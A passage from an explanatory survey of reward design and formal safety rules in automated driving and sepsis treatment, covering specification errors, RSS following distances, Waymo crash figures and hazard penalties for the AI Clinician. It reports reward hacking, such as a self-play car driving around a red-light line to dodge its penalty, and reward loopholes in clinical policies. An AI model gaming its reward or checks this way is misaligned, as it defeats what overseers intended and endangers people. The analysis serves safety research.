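Cameras cause a different difficulty, because nobody can write a formula that defines a person in terms of pixels. The requirement refers to the distance d, which a separate program, called a labelling function, has to calculate from the image. Olivieri and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating this function as a black box, which they consider prone to errors and which they say makes the formula harder to interpret. If a worker in dark clothes stands 1 metre away in front of a dark shelf, and the program reports the distance to a wall 8 metres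 away, the robustness score at that moment is +7. The proof is still valid, but it applies to the reported distance rather than the worker's actual distance.

### Can people write and read specifications?

Even with a perfect sensor and a perfect proof, the formula itself can be wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, points out that nothing protects users who misread their own formula, because the tool applies it as written. One mistake found in that line of research is leaving out the "always" operator, G. Without it, the formula d > 1 covers only the first moment of a run, so the run with distances of 5, 5, 0.9 and 5 metres would pass.

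In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can read such formulas. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification for one team's movements, and asked whether every plan that met the specification would win. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. The correct answer was yes for half of the specifications, so always answering yes would have scored about 50%.

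Participants did lean towards that answer. They mostly recognised valid specifications, but were usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose, which are the ones a safety review most needs to catch. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were especially likely to be overconfident. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no clear difference. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than the authors.

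Participants in a smaller study, *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), interpreted objectives much more accurately. The study showed 15 people, most of them without training in AI, a goal or a table of rewards for a simple robot and asked them to pick the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. However, they only had to recognise one behaviour that fitted, which is far easier than considering every behaviour a formula allows, as Siu's participants had to. Siu's task is closer to what validation requires.

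People did worse at writing objectives in the same study. Another 15 people watched a robot and tried to write an objective that would produce what they had seen. They got 82% of the goals and 53% of the rewards wrong. Many included facts that were true for only part of the video, such as that the robot was holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. When new videos showed which facts had stopped being true, the error rates were 27% for goals and 33% for rewards, though only five people took part. About three in ten objectives were still wrong, even though the tasks had only six or seven facts and no element of chance.

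Language models can now do much of the writing. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that a system based on GPT-4o, now an older model, correctly translated about 95% of short English requirements on three academic benchmarks. If a specification has 20 such requirements and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are translated correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six newer models on 15 requirements from real software documents and judged the models good enough to be useful in practice. They stress that people without training in logic still find the formulas hard to check, so they had each model explain which part of the formula came from which part of the sentence.

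A translator can also answer fixed questions about an instruction, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter, and assemble the formula from the answers. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. On a set of instructions for a mine rover, it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best language model trained on the same data. Every formula it produces is grammatical, but Schön and colleagues note that a grammatical formula can still mean something other than what the user intended.

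The warehouse requirement at the start of this section has a fault of this kind. It says that the robot must always stay more than 1 metre from people, which rules out anyone unloading it at the dock. The version with "until" allows unloading, but it also allows the robot to drive into someone after it has docked. People may find such faults more easily in an example than in a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which a person labels example runs as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language, while the software works out the formula. A run in which a worker unloads the docked robot would distinguish the two versions, because only the one with "until" allows it. The method has not yet been tried with human users.

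## What do rewards and formal rules achieve in automated driving?

Any reward for driving sets how much progress makes up for a crash. Knox and colleagues calculated this amount for published rewards in a review of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of which they studied in detail. Their results, released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, describe an early period of the field, but their method works on any reward.

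### The price of a crash

Nine of the ten rewards allowed a simple comparison between a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the higher return to the car that crashes.

A second test adds a successful trip and looks for the mixture of successes and crashes that is worth exactly as much as staying parked. Suppose a 10 km trip earns +100 if it succeeds and −50 if it ends in a crash halfway, while staying parked earns 0. If p is the probability of success, the break-even point is

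100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3

At that point the car crashes on two trips out of three. The three trips cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km, so the car has one crash per 10 km. In general,

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

A policy that crashes slightly less often than once every 10 km therefore has a higher return than a parked car. To move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, the designer would have to set the value of a crash to about −10 million.

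None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still rank level with a parked one. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

Thirteen of the 19 papers also used reward shaping, such as rewards for staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes gives a car an incentive to stay in its lane even when a pedestrian nearby behaves unpredictably. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward.

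One argument for low crash penalties is that an untrained car crashes constantly, so a penalty of 10 million might teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, so that the final policy is still trained on the true penalty.

### Driving among copies of itself

Researchers have since moved to far larger simulations. In self-play, every vehicle in the simulator uses the same policy, which learns from all their experience at once. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way for 1.6 billion km in Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. The policy learned without recordings of human driving, yet it beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks.

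The reward is still a weighted sum. A simulated driver has one to four goals per trip. It earns 1 point for each goal it reaches and loses points for crashing, leaving the road, crossing a stop line at a red light or braking harshly. The weights vary at random from driver to driver, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. Because the policy receives the reward weights as an input, engineers can select a cautious style without retraining.

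In the cautious style that the team used to test safety, the reward subtracts 3 points for a crash plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, or 4 points at 10 m/s. On a trip with four goals, success earns 4 points, and a crash after the second goal leaves 2 − 4 = −2. If we ignore the smaller terms, 4 to −2 is the same ratio as +100 to −50, so a car that crashes once per trip length driven would break even, and the reward would do badly in Knox and colleagues' test.

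The trained policy nevertheless drove more than 3 million km in simulation between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and 24,800 km per crash in a study of San Francisco.

Even under a lenient reward, every crash lowers the return, so a policy with enough practice will avoid crashes wherever this barely slows its progress. The leniency matters when safety and progress conflict, as they do at a long red light. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step. If the goals ahead are worth 4 points, a wait of 10 seconds reduces their value by about 0.13 points and a wait of two minutes by about 1.3. The largest penalty for crossing on red is 1 point, so the policy would get a higher return by running the two-minute light.

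Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by limiting red lights to 10 seconds during training. They found that the policy also waited at longer lights in the benchmarks. But the reward still favours running a long light, so resuming training with realistic signals could teach the policy to do so.

The figure of 3 million km also comes from favourable conditions. All the other cars were cautious copies of the same policy, and the team had removed the random disturbances to vehicle movement that it used in training. On a benchmark of 44,097 short scenes built from recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions. The team judged that only five of these were avoidable and the policy's fault. It attributed the others to the simulated traffic or to scenes that began with the car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian.

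Good results in a simulator may not carry over to the road, even if the simulator has been accurate before. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a simulator can correctly predict one policy's crash rate but not the next one's. The new policy might occasionally do something strange that confuses human drivers, and the simulator might not model their confusion. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, report that pure self-play can produce effective but "alien" driving conventions that don't fit with people's.

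Automated cars can also be too cautious. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that most failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which the car keeps giving way or gets stuck in a deadlock. Their method returns to an earlier point in the failed trip and tries other driving styles, including more aggressive ones. It trains the policy to imitate a successful attempt only if that attempt causes no other vehicle to crash or leave the road. This check is separate from the reward, so a faster arrival can't offset harm to someone else.

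### Traffic lights and stop signs in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar but smaller policies on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them on real roads. They then tested the policies on CARLA, a driving simulator with its own benchmark, and examined 110 red-light violations one by one.

In about 16% of these, the car hacked the reward. The training simulator represented a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and deducted points only for crossing that line on red. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the junction without a penalty.

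The other 84% probably came from a difference in how the training reward and CARLA define running a red light. The training reward penalised a car for touching the line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has already crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. Benchmarks differ even more widely. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan, another benchmark, ignores red lights in its score.

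Sisask and colleagues deliberately left any incentive to stop at stop signs out of the Tartu reward, because their map didn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs. They watched 117 of the resulting violations in CARLA. In 62% there was nobody to give way to, in 24% the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

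They also staged 63 encounters in which a car on a side road should have given way to a car on the main road. None ended in a collision, but in 59% the car on the main road gave way instead. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid collisions but not who had priority. That works when every car runs the same policy, but a human on the main road will expect the other car to wait.

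The policy treated pedestrians similarly inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing, and in 15% of the tests with someone already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them.

The traffic-light loophole is easy to close with a further penalty for driving through the junction on red. Giving way is harder to reward, because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car gave way. A formal specification would need the same algorithm, so switching from a reward to a rule would not solve the problem. Sisask and colleagues suggest learning such behaviour from human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues do this with a small amount of human data, and Wei and colleagues describe the Cornelisse method as a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates people. This penalty resembles the one Laidlaw and colleagues used to keep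 a policy close to ordinary behaviour.

### Training on written traffic rules

Another approach is to turn written traffic rules into a reward. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) did this with parts of the UK Highway Code in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. Their model receives a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation instruction, and outputs throttle and steering. They first trained it to imitate an automated driver in CARLA, then trained it further with three rules in first-order logic, which cover speed for the conditions, following distance, and priority for pedestrians and cyclists.

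For each possible action, a simple model of the car's motion predicts the next moment, and a logic program checks the rules that apply. A rule scores +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if not. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for satisfied rules, minus the squared difference between the action and the automated driver's action.

The share of checks the model passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6% with the best of three training methods. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how often the model obeyed each rule when that rule applied.

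| Rule | After imitation | After training on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for the conditions | 96% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87% | 90% |
| Priority for pedestrians and cyclists | 0% | 100% |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because a car passes the priority check by starting to slow down, even if it then doesn't let the pedestrian cross. The tests used about 3,600 recorded images and did not require the model to complete a drive.

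The reward also leaves out finishing the journey, smooth driving and passenger comfort. Only the imitation term discourages needless braking, and it is weak. Coasting when the automated driver would use half throttle lowers the reward by 0.5² = 0.25 points, while satisfying a rule instead of breaking it raises the reward by about 2 points when no other rule applies. When driving straight, the best method braked in 38.7% of its decisions, compared with about 30% for the other two. Because the tests had no journey to finish, it is impossible to tell how much of that braking was necessary.

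The checks also depend on a second AI model that describes each image. If that model misses a pedestrian, the priority rule doesn't apply and the car isn't penalized for driving on. Dagda and colleagues report an improvement from 43.6% to 100% on icy roads, but they collected their training data in clear and rainy weather, so some of the "ice" may have been wet road.

Another weakness is that the model learns from a weighted average of the rule scores, even though the rules themselves are formal. If two rules apply, keeping a proper distance from the car ahead cancels out a failure to slow down for a child.

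### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye wanted rules that a car would obey whatever its reward. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It covers rear-end collisions, cutting in, right of way, places with poor visibility, and the duty to avoid a crash if the car can do so without causing another.

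RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from driving into it.

For a car that follows another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as B while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and only then brakes, at b. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels before it stops.

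Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and a is 3 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², the gap must be 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. The table shows how the required gap changes with the assumptions.

| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 24 m |
| 4 | 8 | 43 m |
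| 4 | 10 | 48 m |
| 4 | Stops instantly | 68 m |

The proof follows from the definition. Before the rear car can hit the front car, the gap must shrink to the safe distance. From that moment, RSS requires the rear car to accelerate at no more than a during the response time and then to brake at b or harder. The formula guarantees enough room for this, so the cars can't collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe, and then the same argument applies again.

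Like the shields described earlier, RSS doesn't depend on how the car chooses its actions, so engineers can place it on top of a learned policy. Some companies already combine learning with separate checks. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says its self-play policy proposes several paths and a safety layer checks them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck commits to one.

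### Objections to RSS

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. A car that follows at 43 metres has obeyed RSS, but if the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the gap may be 25 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say assuming instant stops everywhere would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set values such as B, because these determine what drivers may assume about each other. This would make the choice public, but the regulator would still have to decide how much risk to accept for a shorter gap.

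Other road users may not follow the rules. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to automatic braking in cars with human drivers, offers its formal guarantees for when everyone complies. In mixed traffic, compliance ensures at most that a car doesn't cause a crash, and its passengers can still be hurt in a crash that someone else causes.

The formula also needs correct measurements. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but the sensors measure 20, the car keeps a gap of 43 metres when it needs 54. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting every object with at least two independent sensing systems, and argue that recorded data from around 100,000 hours of driving would then be enough to validate them. The argument relies on the systems failing independently, but heavy rain could affect both at once.

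*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the more technical criticism that RSS describes the cars' motion with equations but doesn't state its rules in a formal logic, so nobody can derive what the rules imply together. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this by expressing RSS in the language of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, and proving that cars don't collide along the direction of the road. The proof also applies to Python code generated from the model, and monitors report when a simulation departs from the model's assumptions. The proof doesn't cover cars cutting in from the side.

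### Traffic law and ranked rules

RSS covers only part of what a driver must do. To include more, researchers have translated traffic law into temporal logic, as Maierhofer and colleagues did for German motorways in 2020. A rule for red lights might read

G (red → ¬cross)

which means that whenever the light is red, the car is not crossing the line. Translation forces someone to define "cross". If it means touching the line painted across the car's own lane, the Tartu car that drove around the line satisfies the formula. The formula excludes that trick only if "cross" means entering the junction from any lane.

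Exceptions to traffic rules are harder to formalise. The UK Highway Code generally forbids drivers to cross a solid white centre line, but lets them cross it to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A formula that omitted this exception would keep a car waiting behind a broken-down lorry until the lorry was towed. Encoding the exception requires a definition of "clear" and a way to distinguish a broken-down lorry from one waiting in traffic.

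Sometimes a car can't satisfy every rule at once. Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019, rank the rules for such cases. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory breaks it, and the car compares trajectories on the highest-ranked rule first. It considers lower-ranked rules only if the higher ones don't settle the choice. Designers can leave two rules unranked relative to each other if they can't agree on an order.

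Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The rules, in order of priority, are to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of space, to stay on the correct side of the line, and to avoid delay.

| Option | Space short of 1.5 m | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.7 m | 0 m | 0 s |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 30 m | 3 s |
| Stay behind | 0 m | 0 m | 120 s |

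The rulebook rules out squeezing past the cyclist, however much time that would save. With a weighted sum, the car could squeeze past, cross the line to overtake or stay behind, depending on the weights. But the rulebook also keeps the car behind the cyclist, for an hour if necessary, because no amount of delay can outweigh driving a few metres over the line.

Strict ranking is even harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. If the top rule is to minimise the probability of hitting someone, the car never sets off, because staying parked is always safer than driving. The early driving rewards had the opposite problem and accepted far too many crashes per kilometre. Designers can let the car move by treating all risks below some threshold as equal. Choosing that threshold is much the same decision as choosing a break-even point for a reward, but the rulebook states the number openly in one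 place, where a regulator can find it and object to it.

### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes crash figures for its cars in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven about 271 million miles (437 million km) there without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The last two columns below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

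| Type of crash | Difference from human benchmark | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 55 fewer (95%) | about 58 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 357 fewer (82%) | about 435 | about 78 |
| Any injury | 841 fewer (82%) | about 1,026 | about 185 |

The figures include crashes that were other drivers' fault, so lenient judgments about fault can't explain the result. The percentage for serious injuries is the least certain because it is based on about three crashes. Even if the human benchmark were exact, a count that small would be compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

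An earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which Waymo says a scientific journal accepted for publication, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. The Tartu policies behaved worst in these situations. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo also sends its crash data to federal safety authorities, but that its cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. The record therefore supports claims about Waymo's cars on those roads, not about other companies' cars or driving in general.

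Waymo's crash figures give outsiders strong evidence of a large safety improvement, and this evidence doesn't depend on whether Waymo's engineers proved anything about their software. But the figures measure the whole service, including sensors, maps and the choice of where to operate, so they don't show how much any formal method or particular reward contributed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called attempts to guarantee safety by accumulating miles "naive at best", but their target was a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers. They estimated that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles. Waymo has driven less than 1% of that distance. Its record is good evidence that its cars are much safer than human drivers on the roads they use, but it is far too short to show that they meet Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target.

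## What do rewards and safety constraints achieve in medical treatment?

Researchers who train AI systems to choose medical treatments usually have only old hospital records to evaluate them with. These records show how patients fared under their doctors' decisions, but not how they would have fared under the system's. Waymo, by contrast, can measure the safety of its cars by counting crashes on real roads.

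Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail. Doctors give intravenous fluids and drugs that narrow the blood vessels (vasopressors) to keep blood pressure high enough to supply the organs. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs. The problem suits reinforcement learning because doctors keep adjusting both doses as the patient's condition changes.

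The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018 as a proof of concept. It learned from intensive-care records. For each four-hour period, it recommends one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for vasopressors, giving 25 possible actions.

### What the rewards pay for

The AI Clinician's reward is +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after entering intensive care and −100 if not. Survival matters more to patients than any laboratory value, but this reward gives a single number for a long series of decisions. Xu, Habib and colleagues argue in *MEDR* (2026) that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite good treatment, and that the learner can learn the wrong thing from both.

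Many researchers therefore add intermediate rewards. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recommend sepsis treatment. Their reward uses the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

| Event | Points |
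|---|---|
| Patient survives | +15 |
| Patient dies | −15 |
| SOFA score rises by 1 in a four-hour step | −0.125 |
| SOFA score stays the same, above 0 | −0.025 |
| Lactate rises by 1 mmol/L in a step | −1.52 |
| Treatment breaks a sepsis guideline | −10 |

A fall in SOFA or lactate adds as much to the reward as an equal rise subtracts. The lactate term is −2 × tanh(change), and tanh stays between −1 and 1, so it can never add or subtract more than 2 points in a single step.

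These weights contain medical judgements that are easy to miss. A rise of 1 mmol/L in lactate lowers the reward as much as a 12-point rise in the SOFA score, which is half the scale.

The levelling-off also creates a loophole. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The system loses 2.0 points for the jump and earns 6.1 for the four falls, so it gains 4.1 points even though the patient's lactate ends where it began. Potential-based shaping would prevent this. Wu and colleagues don't report that their model learned to exploit the loophole.

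To keep training stable, they also limit each patient's total to between −20 and 20 points. A patient who dies already has −15, so, leaving aside the smaller terms, breaking a guideline can then subtract only 5 more points instead of 10, and any further penalty has no effect.

Designers can also keep some measurements out of the reward. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) is a set of simulated patients for testing treatment policies. Its sepsis reward depends on a version of the SOFA score and on vasopressor use, and it tracks lactate separately as a safety measure. Because the reward function does not directly reward a policy for lowering lactate, the lactate readings provide partly independent evidence about the policy.

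### Scoring a policy on other people's decisions

To estimate how a new policy would perform from records of decisions made by others, researchers use off-policy evaluation. A common method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have:

V = Σ ρᵢGᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

Here Gᵢ is the return for patient i. For each decision in the patient's record, researchers divide the new policy's probability of making that decision by the doctors' probability of making it. The weight ρᵢ is the product of these ratios.

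Long treatments make this unreliable. Suppose doctors randomly gave a drug at half of all decisions, and the new policy always gives it. After ten decisions, a patient who received the drug every time has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and every other patient has a weight of 0. Among 1,000 patients, on average only about one will have received the drug every time. If that patient lived, the estimated survival rate is 100%.

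Other estimators add a model of how patients respond, which reduces this problem but makes the estimate depend on the model. Estimators can also give conflicting results for the same policy. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a version of the AI Clinician scored 9.94 against the doctors' 5.27 under weighted importance sampling. When they applied the weights decision by decision, it scored slightly worse than the doctors, 9.88 against 10.82.

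According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, researchers should treat agreement among estimators only as a diagnostic, because the estimators share assumptions. For example, if doctors withheld a drug from patients who looked frail and nobody recorded frailty, the estimators could agree perfectly and still all credit the drug with benefits it doesn't have.

### When the reward changes

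In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained policies with the same algorithm on 25,370 intensive-care stays, changing only the reward. The first reward used survival alone. The second added SOFA and lactate, and the third added a score based on vital signs. For the fourth, a language model rated each patient's course from 1 to 5 using discharge summaries, and a reward model learned from comparisons between patients.

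Tan and colleagues measured whether patients did worse the further their treatment departed from what each policy recommended. On mortality, the policies from three of the rewards (survival alone, SOFA with lactate, and discharge summaries) looked almost the same, with regression coefficients of about 0.5. But the discharge-summary policy was associated with lighter treatment, while the outcome-based rewards led to more aggressive treatment. Rewards that look equally good on mortality can therefore produce policies that recommend different amounts of fluid and drugs. The study doesn't show which amount is right, because the patients whose treatment departed most from a policy may also have been the most ill.

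Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested reward weights directly, though for ventilator settings in COVID-19 patients and not for sepsis. They trained 69,120 models, using six balances between short-term measurements, such as oxygen levels, and final outcomes, such as death. They used each model with and without a restriction on its actions, which gave 138,240 policies, of which 17,182 scored well at first. When the researchers scored those 17,182 again with other weights, 44% were suboptimal. A hospital that chose among the high scorers would have had a good chance of picking a policy whose score depended on one team's choice of weights.

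The restriction on actions is a simple formal rule outside the reward. A policy can change each ventilator setting by at most one level at a time, so it can't suddenly switch an unstable patient to a very different setting.

Intermediate rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior. Xu and colleagues report reward hacking when designers simply add them to a survival reward, because the system can collect bonuses for stability by keeping patients safe without helping them improve. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes mostly from scoring candidate rewards on the team's own measures rather than from observing a policy hold back a patient's recovery. Still, any reward that gives a bonus for every stable hour creates this incentive.

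### Four hazards and a penalty

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, checked the AI Clinician against rules separate from its reward. With help from clinical experts, they defined four hazards covering too much and too little of each treatment. They then counted hazardous decisions at 984,269 points in patients' records.

| Hazard | Definition | Times a patient was at risk | Times doctors did it |
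|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Blood pressure below 55, no vasopressor, at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Too much vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95, highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Untreated lack of fluid | Blood pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5, no fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| Too much fluid | Blood pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated, highest fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

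Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in mmHg. Venous pressure, which doctors measure in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation. One decision can meet two definitions, so the rows add up to more than the doctors' total below.

The original AI Clinician chose hazardous actions less often than the doctors did. The difference was statistically significant for every hazard except untreated lack of fluid. Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision in the training records and retrained the system. They found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the policy.

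| | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained with the penalty | 18,929 | 1.92% |

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained system made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the doctors. The original system, trained without the penalty, had already achieved about half of that improvement. Adding the penalty removed only 1,150 of the original system's 20,079 hazardous recommendations, or 6%.

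The size of the penalty partly explains this. The rewards for survival and death differ by 200 points, so, ignoring discounting, the 30-point penalty equals a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival. The system still recommends a hazardous action when it estimates that the action improves the chance of survival by more than that.

The records can easily produce a false estimate of this kind. Untreated low blood pressure is by far the most common of the four hazards, and Festor and colleagues found that doctors tended to leave it untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate. Those patients were more likely to survive anyway. Unless the system's measurements fully capture how ill each patient was, leaving low pressure untreated will look like good treatment.

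The AI Clinician's design may also have diluted the penalty. As first published, it sorted patients into 750 groups and gave everyone in a group the same advice. If a fifth of the patients in a group have a pressure below 55, the average penalty for leaving the group untreated is 6 points instead of 30. A much larger penalty would change the advice for the whole group, including the four-fifths whose pressure is not that low.

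Festor and colleagues also report that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. Off-policy evaluation gave the original policy a value of 99.5, the retrained policy 90 and the doctors' policy 0, and a harsher reward was bound to lower the value somewhat. But on a scale from −100 to +100, 99.5 would mean that more than 99% of patients survive. In the similar records that Wu and colleagues used, a third of patients died within 90 days. The estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the treatment is to be nearly perfect, so the small drop is weak evidence of how the penalty would affect real patients.

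The comparison with doctors may not hold elsewhere either. Wu and colleagues adapted two of the hazards as a test and never used them in training. On their data, a version of the AI Clinician recommended extreme overdoses in 2.34% of decisions, compared with 0.19% for the doctors. Their own model did so in 0.14%. It recommended extreme underdoses in 0.08% of decisions, compared with 0.35% for the doctors.

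### When the hazardous treatment is right

A shield could block all of these recommendations, since the four definitions are exact and use measurements the system already has. For some patients, however, the blocked treatment would be the right one. After a bleed around the brain, arteries can go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal to keep blood flowing through them. A ban on high doses at high blood pressure would block this treatment.

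A dying patient may no longer want aggressive treatment. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude such patients from the data but expect that some remained, and their untreated low blood pressure counts as a hazard in the figures above.

Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison over a range of values. A shield needs a single cut-off. If it is set at 55 mmHg, for example, the shield will treat patients at 54 and 56 mmHg differently, although their conditions may be the same.

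A shield that blocks "no treatment" to prevent undertreatment has to substitute another action. Fluids might help one patient with low blood pressure but harm another whose heart is failing. Festor and colleagues list giving fluids to patients with heart failure among the hazards that a complete system should also cover. With enough such rules, a shield might forbid every available action.

The solid white line and the broken-down lorry raised the same problem, but the exceptions to traffic rules are at least written down. In sepsis, the reason for an exception may be a diagnosis or a patient's wish that was never given to the system. An advisory system can handle such cases by withholding its recommendation and leaving the decision to a doctor. A system that controls a pump by itself would need some other way to detect the exception.

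### The vasopressin study

Another sepsis study concerns the narrower decision of when to add a second drug. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low. No trial has established the best moment to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin.

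The model learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table covers the second test group.

| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
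| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients had lower odds of dying in hospital when the doctors' decisions matched the model's (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). They were also less likely to need dialysis or similar treatment.

This doesn't prove that following the model would save lives. A team that watches a patient closely may start vasopressin early and also give antibiotics sooner, and the antibiotics could account for the benefit. The study had no data on the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that, to explain the whole result, a hidden factor would need to be 1.46 times as common among patients whose treatment matched the model and change the risk of death by the same ratio. A factor that strong is quite plausible in intensive care.

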